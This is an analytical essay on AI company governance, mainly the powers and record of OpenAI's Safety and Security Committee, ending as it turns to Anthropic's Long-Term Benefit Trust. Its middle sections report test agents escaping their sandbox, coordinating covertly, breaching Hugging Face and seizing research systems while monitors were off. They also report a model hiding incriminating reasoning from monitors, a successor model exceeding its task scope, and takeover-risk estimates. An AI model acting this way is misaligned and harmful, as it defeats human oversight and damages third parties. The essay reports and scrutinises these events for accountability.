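Toner and McCauley concluded from their defeat that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (Toner and McCauley, 2024, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, The Economist). They had joined the board hoping its structure could be a model for other developers, but now wanted governments to regulate the industry instead. As further evidence, they cited Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, according to *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024).

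Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation but rejected the account of the dismissal, citing WilmerHale's finding that it did not arise from concerns about product safety. They added that when ChatGPT launched, the model it ran on had been available for more than eight months, and that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

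Taylor and Summers's point about ChatGPT does not answer Toner's complaint about the lack of notice. Altman's openness with the new directors is weak evidence of how he treated the old ones, because a chief executive who has just been dismissed for a lack of candour has a strong reason to be candid for a while. Taylor and Summers were also arguing about whether the board should have dismissed Altman. They said little about Toner and McCauley's larger claim that a board like theirs cannot enforce such a decision.

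Their claim is still too broad to rest on one episode, particularly one in which the board made so many mistakes. Toner acknowledged at the trial that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files or sought views from Microsoft or any other investor. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Nadella's verdict was "amateur city". He was hardly neutral, but WilmerHale also found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company.

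The directors' worst misjudgment was probably choosing Murati as interim chief executive. She agreed with many of their complaints about Altman but had wanted him to remain chief executive, which they apparently had not established before they signed. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

A clear explanation on the Friday would probably not have saved the decision to remove Altman. *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* comes close to the opposite view, and cites Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought that the directors meant well but owed everyone affected a convincing account. But the two people who knew the evidence best both changed sides. Murati had supplied most of it, and Sutskever had believed it and written it up in a memo, yet within three days both had signed the employees' letter. Sutskever said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, and called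 his reversal "a Hail Mary". Since even the memo's author changed sides, publishing it would probably not have won over 750 people who had equity to lose and another job waiting. Altman's side would also have found the secondhand stories in it quite quickly.

An explanation might have worked on Friday, before the staff had written their letter and Microsoft had offered them jobs. If the chief scientist and the new interim chief executive had told the staff that afternoon what they had seen, fewer people might have rallied to Altman, and Microsoft would have had a less united team to hire. By Monday, every employee was more concerned with whether the company would survive than with whether Altman had been honest.

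The settlement also suggests that insulated boards are not simply powerless. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman lost theirs for the time being, and Altman faced an outside investigation. These gains were modest, and Altman was back on the board within four months, but a powerless board would not have won them. The directors could legally have refused to settle, though they would then have governed an organization with few or no employees. Marcus argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that their decision to step down rather than let OpenAI dissolve is evidence that they wanted to preserve it.

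A board elected by shareholders would have been just as exposed to a walkout, but it would probably have consulted its largest investor before acting, and might have had that investor's support on the Monday. OpenAI's directors had kept investors out of the decision, as the structure intended, and afterwards they had no ally with money or computers. Poor preparation explains why the crisis grew so quickly, but even a more skilful board would have needed to persuade either the staff or Microsoft, because its legal authority alone would not have been enough.

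The choice of tool matters most for release decisions. If the board had ordered a two-month delay to one model, the employees would have kept their chief executive, their share sale and their jobs, and Microsoft would have lost some revenue from one product. 750 people would probably not have threatened to resign over that. However, a chief executive who strongly objected could threaten to leave rather than comply, and the directors would then have to win over the same staff and the same supplier as in November 2023. A board can safely insist on a delay if the company could survive the chief executive's resignation, and OpenAI's directors had good reason in 2023 to believe that the company would not survive Altman's.

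## The legal powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 had no ready way to block the release of an individual model. Their successors gained one in stages. In May 2024 OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group that reviewed the company's safety practices. Altman, the chief executive, was thus a member of the committee that examined his own decisions.

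The committee recommended changes to its own role after a 90-day review, and OpenAI announced them in September 2024, according to The Decoder. Altman left the committee. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, writes that people saw his departure as making it more independent. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, now chaired the committee. The other members were D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman ten months earlier; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

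Senior managers would now brief the committee on the evaluations of major new models, and the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. The Decoder says the committee holds this power "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee's four members could stop a model by themselves. The board had granted the committee's powers by written resolution and could presumably have withdrawn them the same way.

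In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, the nonprofit would have run charitable projects in health care, education and science, with no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because they supervise charities. After they pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and the attorneys general spent the following months negotiating the terms.

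### What the agreements of October 2025 provide

The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI's nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025) has 28 numbered paragraphs. Delaware's statement of no objection contains many of the same terms.

Under paragraph 11, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safety measures or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This matters because OpenAI's executives control the thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and the company's leadership decides on them. If the committee could act only on models that had crossed a threshold, executives could prevent it from acting by raising the threshold.

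Paragraph 11 also lets the committee act on dangers the framework leaves out. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee is also concerned about how chatbots affect people's mental health.

A nonprofit's committee has no automatic authority over a separate company, so paragraph 9 requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It also keeps the committee inside the nonprofit, whose directors owe their duties to the mission and the public.

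Under Paragraph 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The same rule covers everything the committee's members do in their official role, which protects a decision to halt a model. The clause is in Article III of the company's certificate of incorporation, which the company cannot amend without the foundation's written approval.

A director could still bring money into the discussion by arguing that OpenAI has to earn enough to stay at the frontier, and that staying there serves the mission. Paragraph 8 rules out shareholders' returns as a reason in themselves, but it would be hard to use against a director who sincerely believed this argument.

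Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and not of the company. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that board regularly gets, plus any additional information it gets about safety. The chair learns nothing this way if executives don't inform the board, so these rights would not have helped in November 2022, when the board did not know that ChatGPT was coming. Managers also brief the committee on major releases, and the Preparedness Framework allows it to demand reports from them, though it has to know enough to ask.

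The committee also needs people who can check what executives tell it. Under paragraph 13, the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research, models and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. The committee could therefore ask for engineers to repeat a worrying test. But those engineers would still work for the executives whose launch they were examining, and paragraph 13 reserves no staff or budget for the committee. Not For Private Gain argues that it is unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee thousands of employees alone, and that the committee should have full-time staff and outside experts.

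The foundation can back up the committee by choosing the company's directors. Paragraph 2 gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint them for as long as the foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. The foundation can also remove directors, but so can other shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

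Shareholders would find it hard to dismiss a director if the foundation objected. The foundation owns 26% of the shares, so if each share carries one vote, the holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support the dismissal. The foundation would then choose the replacement. Still, a director who expects to annoy Microsoft and the other large investors has some reason to worry about being dismissed.

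### Who decides when nobody objects

The agreements left release decisions with the chief executive or a delegate, who decides under the Preparedness Framework after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, described the same division of roles in November. The framework's newest published version appears to be the second, from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach when it published a companion document in May 2026. In August the company announced a rewrite because, Constantin reports, the framework dated mostly from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The company was still using it to classify Astra on 1 September.

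The Delaware Department of Justice calls the committee "a critical decision maker", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it would have the power to stop the release of a new product. The committee does have the final say if it chooses to step in, but these accounts do not mean that every model needs its consent before release.

The phrase "effective approval right" in paragraph 9 suggests instead that the contract requires the committee's approval before each release, which would be a stronger power than a veto. If the committee decides by majority and its four members split evenly, a release would go ahead if the committee had only a veto, but not if the release needed its approval.

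The committee's power is better read as a veto. Paragraph 9 requires the approval right to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and under the framework then in force, the chief executive made decisions and the committee could review them. Paragraph 11 also refers to "halting" a release that would otherwise be allowed, which makes most sense if releases go ahead by default. The contract itself could contradict this reading, but OpenAI has not published it.

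The framework also gives "the Board", not the committee, the power to reverse an executive's decision. OpenAI wrote that version before the restructuring, when it had a single main board, so it is unclear from the text whether "the Board" now means the foundation's board or the company's. This should make little difference to a halt, because the memorandum is a later agreement with a state and names the committee.

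Someone also has to decide which models get a full review, which was the point in dispute over GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers minor updates only if they unexpectedly make a model much more capable. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, which is safer than relying on one executive's account of what the lawyers said. But the company's leadership appoints the group, and the committee's briefings cover "major" releases, so the committee might never hear of a dangerous update that the group had wrongly classed as minor.

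The committee has less say over the rules themselves. When OpenAI makes a material change to its Frontier Governance Framework, the companion document written for regulators, it presents the change to the committee "for oversight". OpenAI's published procedure does not require the committee's approval.

### What the public text leaves open

No public document defines "safety and security". Paragraph 8 comes closest, by including whatever the committee's members do in their official role. This may help the committee, because it can bring a disputed question under the mission-only rule by taking it up. If it doesn't, the company's directors could treat the question as ordinary business and consider revenue. For example, a decision to launch a companion chatbot for lonely people could be treated as either a safety question or ordinary business.

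Two documents would answer many of the remaining questions: the contract between the nonprofit and the company, and the written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. The memorandum quotes only one passage from the consent, about "overseeing and reviewing" safety processes. The rest might contain voting rules, deadlines or a right of appeal to the full board. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the consent immediately, and OpenAI could do so without revealing anything about a model.

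When the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so three of the committee's four members served on both boards. They have the same legal duty on safety questions in both roles, so the roles conflict less than they appear to. But they also spend much of their time on the company's growth. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

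Under paragraph 14, OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano joined the foundation in September 2026. Directors who serve on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards must also take annual training on keeping their two sets of duties separate, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

The memorandum protects the committee's authority better than its membership. It sets no conditions on who may serve, except for the chair. It requires the company's audit, compensation and nominating committees to consist entirely of independent directors, but has no such rule for the SSC. Unless the unpublished consent forbids it, the foundation's board could put Altman back on the committee, or replace members who had blocked a model's release with others who would allow it, without changing the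 committee's formal powers.

The foundation's finances are another concern. The committee's members may have no shares of their own, but the charity they serve holds a stake that was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or roughly 17% a year. Not For Private Gain argues that this rewards speed and might bias decisions about releases. The money would go to charity, so the temptation differs from a shareholder's, but a director who wants to fund medical research could be just as reluctant to delay a release.

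### Who can enforce the terms

| Term | Paragraph | Who can enforce it, and how |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The foundation appoints the company's directors | 2 | The foundation, through its Class N shares |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | 8 | The foundation, by removing directors; the attorneys general, in court |
| The committee has an approval right | 9 | The foundation, under its contract with the company; California, if the nonprofit fails to secure that right |
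| The chair attends meetings and receives information | 10 | The chair, by insisting on it; the attorneys general, if OpenAI refuses |
| The committee can halt a release | 11 | The committee gives the order; the foundation can sue the company or remove directors who defy it; the attorneys general can sue |
| The company supplies staff and technology | 13 | The foundation's board, whose view prevails in a dispute |
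| A second director serves only the nonprofit | 14 | The attorneys general, once the year has passed |
| OpenAI gives notice of major changes | 11 and 19 | California, in court |

The overlap between the boards is most damaging to enforcement, because the foundation is the natural party to enforce most of these terms. If the company ignored the committee, the foundation's directors would have to sue a company that most of them also direct, or remove themselves and their colleagues from its board.

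California's attorney general can bring a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither the state nor the nonprofit can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The memorandum applies only to those two parties, so the case would be against the nonprofit, which would then have to make the company comply. An outsider harmed by a release probably could not sue under the memorandum. Delaware's attorney general can also act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties. Not For Private Gain points out that this could include a committee allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

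Proving such a case would be difficult, because the SSC keeps its proceedings confidential. Not For Private Gain asks the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of how the SSC reached its important decisions. The memorandum contains no such requirement. It provides for California's officials to meet regularly with the company's senior staff and with the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee, but not with the SSC.

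The notice rules are also weaker for changes to the committee than for changes to other parts of the structure. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' written notice to California before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own Class N rights or the relocation of either headquarters out of the state. The state can hire experts to study such a proposal at the nonprofit's expense. For a material change to the committee's authority, paragraph 11 requires only "advance notice", with no minimum period and no provision for experts. Amendments to the approval contract need only reach the attorney general "promptly", which could be after they take effect.

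California is entitled to notice of changes, and paragraph 11 also commits OpenAI to preserving the committee's power to halt releases. If the nonprofit abolished that power, California could argue that doing so broke the agreement, however much warning the nonprofit gave. OpenAI could reply that the parties would not have required notice of changes if they had meant to forbid them. A court would have to decide, and the model in question might have been on sale for months by then.

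### What the nonprofit kept and what it lost

Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Her office spent more than a year on its review and hired its own lawyers and financial adviser. OpenAI also emphasised the financial benefit, describing the foundation as potentially "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success".

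Kolter gave a more modest account, telling O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm powers his committee already had. Both accounts can be right, because the committee gained little new authority, but its existing authority is now backed by a promise to two states as well as a resolution of OpenAI's board. The states also preserved a link between the nonprofit and the company's safety decisions that the December 2024 plan would have cut.

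Critics compare the result with OpenAI's earlier structure. Not For Private Gain calls it a "substantial improvement" on the December plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. Until 2025 the nonprofit controlled the management of the business, and the mission came before profit in every decision. The mission now comes first only on safety and security. The nonprofit also lost its claim to profits above a cap and its reserved right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), the very advanced AI that OpenAI exists to build. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now include AGI, which they used to exclude.

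Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a partial counterexample, though it lasted only five days.

The nonprofit probably lost less power over releases than the critics' overall comparison suggests. The old board could have ordered the company to do almost anything, but it learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The committee's power is narrower, but it comes with some rights to information, and two attorneys general can go to court over it.

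The nonprofit's loss of power over other matters can still affect releases. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering matters such as lobbying. The rule also doesn't explicitly cover fundraising or contracts with customers. A company that has promised investors a certain growth rate, or customers a certain model by spring, has made a delay more expensive long before the committee sees any test results. The old board could have refused those promises because they conflicted with the mission, but the committee can object only if it can show that they are a matter of safety or security.

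## How OpenAI's committee has used its powers

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has held back models is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes more of the transcript, in which he said that the committee had asked for information or data before its "final review" on many other occasions, and that these requests had also delayed models. He said the committee had met no pushback.

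Kolter was under oath, but he was describing the record of a committee he leads. The public still does not know which models the committee delayed, when it delayed them, for how long, or what OpenAI changed before releasing them. A formal delay could be a three-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for retraining. The committee gained the power to delay releases in September 2024, so both requests could have come before the October 2025 agreements, when its authority rested only on a resolution of OpenAI's board.

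The lack of pushback is hard to interpret for the same reason. Executives may accept the committee's judgment even when it costs them money, or the committee may have asked only for delays that executives didn't much mind. As far as the public knows, nobody threatened to resign, which fits the lesson of November 2023 that a board risks far less by delaying one model than by dismissing the chief executive.

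The informal delays imply that OpenAI waits for the committee to finish its review before releasing at least some models, because otherwise a request for data could not hold up a launch. The committee's power looks like a veto in the published rules, but executives seem to treat its review as a step they must complete before a major release. This makes the committee stronger than the rules suggest, but only for the models that reach it.

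### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems. It had turned off many of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while looking for solutions to the test.

Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

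Staff had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. The timeline below draws on Axios' report, Not For Private Gain's review and OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | A team saw some of this in late May, but its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
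| 27 June | Used the improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it crashed | Staff opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Re-established contact, got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests |
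| 16 July | Were still active inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly; OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own models |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to start stopping the tests; they made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day |

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", says it "should never have occurred", and accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

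Much less is known about the committee. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes or whether it had taken part in the decisions to keep testing. The committee appears in OpenAI's account only after the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls. A week later, OpenAI said it would go over the completed review with the committee and the company's Safety Advisory Group.

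OpenAI did not mention the committee when it summarised its findings on 26 August, so the public cannot tell whether the committee questioned the conclusions or asked for further changes. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents by 9 September, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for his views, according to a TechCrunch report that Ammon News reposted as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

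In 2022 and 2023, outside directors complained that the chief executive had not told them what he knew. The failure in July 2026 happened below the chief executive. The leaders who responded to the outage had not understood that agents were coordinating, so even a candid executive might have had nothing alarming to report to the committee. A rule requiring staff to tell the committee directly about any escape from a test environment would have alerted it in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

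### A danger that came before any release

The model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the committee could not have prevented the harm by halting a launch. Someone would have had to stop a test or refuse to let it run without monitors.

On paper, the committee's remit extends to hacking tests run with the usual safeguards turned off. When OpenAI gave the committee its present form, *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described it as overseeing safety measures for "model development and deployment". The October 2025 agreements use similar language and also give the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which surely include such tests.

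OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is less help, because it requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face attack, one level lower, at High, and it describes the research prototype as comparable in scale to Sol. If it rated the prototype High as well, that rule would not have applied, and the framework would have given nobody a reason to take the test to the committee.

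A part-time committee could not sensibly have made the decision of 27 June. Under the rules OpenAI adopted afterwards, staff who receive a most serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Nobody can convene a board committee that quickly. But the committee could have asked months earlier which tests ran without monitors, who could stop them, and who had to approve a restart. Asking would have exposed a gap that OpenAI knew how to fill, because it already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

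Not For Private Gain goes further and rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security. The incident is weak evidence for that, because the rule governs directors, and the known decisions to continue the tests came from on-call staff and incident responders. People can also make bad safety decisions without thinking about revenue. The incident is stronger evidence that a rule about what directors may consider has little effect on decisions that never reach them.

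Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems during testing. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's case was more serious, partly because the agents coordinated and because OpenAI noticed the problem early but did not fix it properly.

### From the training pause to Astra's release

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was not involved in the attack, but the company developed it under much stricter conditions. In early August, when staff could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, the company paused all internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes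 the security work as a source of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI published quite detailed evidence that the safeguards had improved. It built a trap from the hardest tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

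Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors rely on. Six days after the release, the company revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's testing, to explain how the trap related to Astra's training. It also added that a model isn't necessarily reliable across settings just because no failures were observed. A sceptical committee should have asked about both points before the release, and may have done so.

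OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations received it first, with paying customers to follow within days, and only a small group of trusted testers got its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The committee can require restrictions like these, but OpenAI did not say in its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September what the committee had reviewed or required.

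TechCrunch wrote that the committee has "the final say" on releases such as Astra's, but this describes its authority, not what it did. The committee very probably reviewed the model, because Kolter had described a final review and the company had been briefing the committee on its new controls since July. It is unknown whether any such review changed the safeguards or the release date. OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it about the Hugging Face incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

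Whoever approved the release had no detailed standard to apply. OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, because the existing version did not specify safeguards for such models. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without updating the framework, and that it was improvising the protections. OpenAI responds that it had announced a rewrite on 18 August, and that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Both accounts can be true, but without a written standard the decision depended more than usual on the judgment of the people making it. A review by people outside management would be most valuable in such a case, and outsiders would most need to know that it had happened.

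Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI withheld its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. This case is clearer than either of Kolter's because the public knows which model OpenAI held back and why. But an announcement that OpenAI chose not to release a model doesn't show whether its executives decided on their own, the committee objected, or the executives expected it to object. In the last case, the committee would have succeeded without leaving a formal record.

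### Part-time members and the people they rely on

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to run its grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September.

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams that test models, build safeguards, train models to behave well and investigate misuse. The committee can draw on their expertise, but they work for the company it oversees and can leave or move to other work. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack.

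When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had its own AI safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both the foundation's and the company's boards, indicated that it did not. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain treats the remark as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the nonprofit's role in oversight. That may read too much into an answer about research staff, since a committee can oversee safety work without doing it. Still, the answer is consistent with the foundation's hiring, which has been for grantmaking rather than oversight.

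The committee lacks staff, though the foundation could afford to hire them. The foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, and in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Even 20 engineers for the committee, at $1 million each, would cost 2% of that budget.

Another complaint concerns the directors' business interests. On 21 July, the day it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced two new members of both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counts six of the foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. By that count, the committee is more independent than the board that appoints it, because only one of its four members, D'Angelo, is among the six. His company Quora is a major customer.

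In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations that study or test AI models, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They could give the committee evidence from people who do not report to OpenAI's executives. How much this strengthens the committee will depend on whether it can choose what they examine and whether it sees their findings before a release.

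### Paul Christiano's appointment and warnings

On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the foundation's board and the committee. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could threaten people. He also advises the US government on testing AI models, and has agreed to recuse himself in that role from OpenAI matters and model evaluations.

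In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

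He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research themselves, and that their improvements would produce better AI researchers, which could speed up progress dramatically. He also argued that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought the recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical worry. He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. He said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

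The committee's known record does badly on that test. The only confirmation of its two formal delays is its chair's sworn statement, and outsiders cannot check what it did about the Hugging Face incident or Astra.

Ten weeks later, Christiano was more worried. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he said in a podcast published on 16 November that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also wanted developers to pause work on better training algorithms, arguing that they cannot yet protect the results from theft. If they later slowed down for safety, an adversary could use the stolen methods to race ahead. He thought fixing the security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. He acknowledged that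 few people share this view and said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

Christiano, a member of OpenAI's safety committee, was publicly calling for developers, including OpenAI, to stop a central part of their work. The committee might have the authority to require this, since theft of algorithms is clearly a security matter. But a halt to research would rest on the committee's general approval right, and the contract that sets the limits of that right is unpublished. A halt would also be far more expensive than delaying one model. Christiano has only one vote, so if the four earlier members all stayed, he would need two of them to agree. He did not say where anyone at OpenAI stood on a pause.

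His appointment also gave the foundation a second director who does not sit on the company's board, as the agreements required by late October. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring, calls this the "bare minimum", since nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. It also suggests that the timing, amid an uproar over safety, had more to do with publicity than governance. That may be so, but he has the same vote regardless, and a company seeking only good publicity could have chosen a director less likely to make such remarks on a podcast.

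### The annual report and California's lawsuit

The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None had appeared by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, and the first was due around the end of October. The group asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee had delayed releases, what staff and money it had, and how it had learned of the Hugging Face incident. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which would help show how broadly OpenAI interprets "safety and security".

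The agreements do not require the report to cover the committee in this detail, and OpenAI could satisfy them by describing its products and charitable grants. But it could also give the dates of the two formal delays, name the models and describe what changed. This would pose little security risk if those models are already on sale.

California may get some of these answers in court. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That allegation does not depend on the restructuring agreements, so the state could try to prove it from the warnings that staff saw in May and June, without showing that anyone broke a promise about the committee.

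To win a claim under the agreements, the state would have to show that the nonprofit had failed to maintain or use its powers of oversight. OpenAI could point to the two delays, the briefings after the attack and Christiano's appointment. California could reply that the committee's remit also covers development, but all its known activity concerned either releases or events after the attack. Even the existing lawsuit might reveal what the committee knew before July, because the state can demand documents. But the memorandum does not require the committee to keep written records of its decisions, so there may be little to hand over.

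## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: how it is built and who can change it

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, had earlier served on its nearest equivalent at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust). OpenAI's committee can halt a release, whereas the Trust elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors, who oversee the executives who decide on releases. That power matters only if the Trust retains it and the trustees choose directors who will oppose management when necessary.

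### The 2023 design

Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large investment round in 2021, according to its announcement of the Trust. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the intervening time to rework the legal structure and look for members. In 2023 it amended its charter to create Class T stock, a special class of shares that only the Trust holds.

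The Trust's right to elect directors grew in steps. According to Morley and colleagues, it would first choose one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising targets. It would have a majority within four years even if Anthropic missed those targets. Anthropic chose this gradual approach so that it could correct an untested structure before it took full effect. It also thought that a company works best with few people to consult when it is young, and needs more checks as it matures and affects more outsiders. The same deal gave investors a new board seat that only those who bought shares in that year's round or later could fill.

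The Trust is a purpose trust with the same aim as Anthropic, so trustees must use their powers to hold the company to the balance that public benefit corporation law requires. A Delaware trust institution serves as administrative trustee alongside the five voting trustees. Its narrow duties keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

The voting trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have had to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments, but they make the final decision. The short terms mean that trustees must judge one another every year, and that a majority can easily drop a colleague who keeps disagreeing with them.

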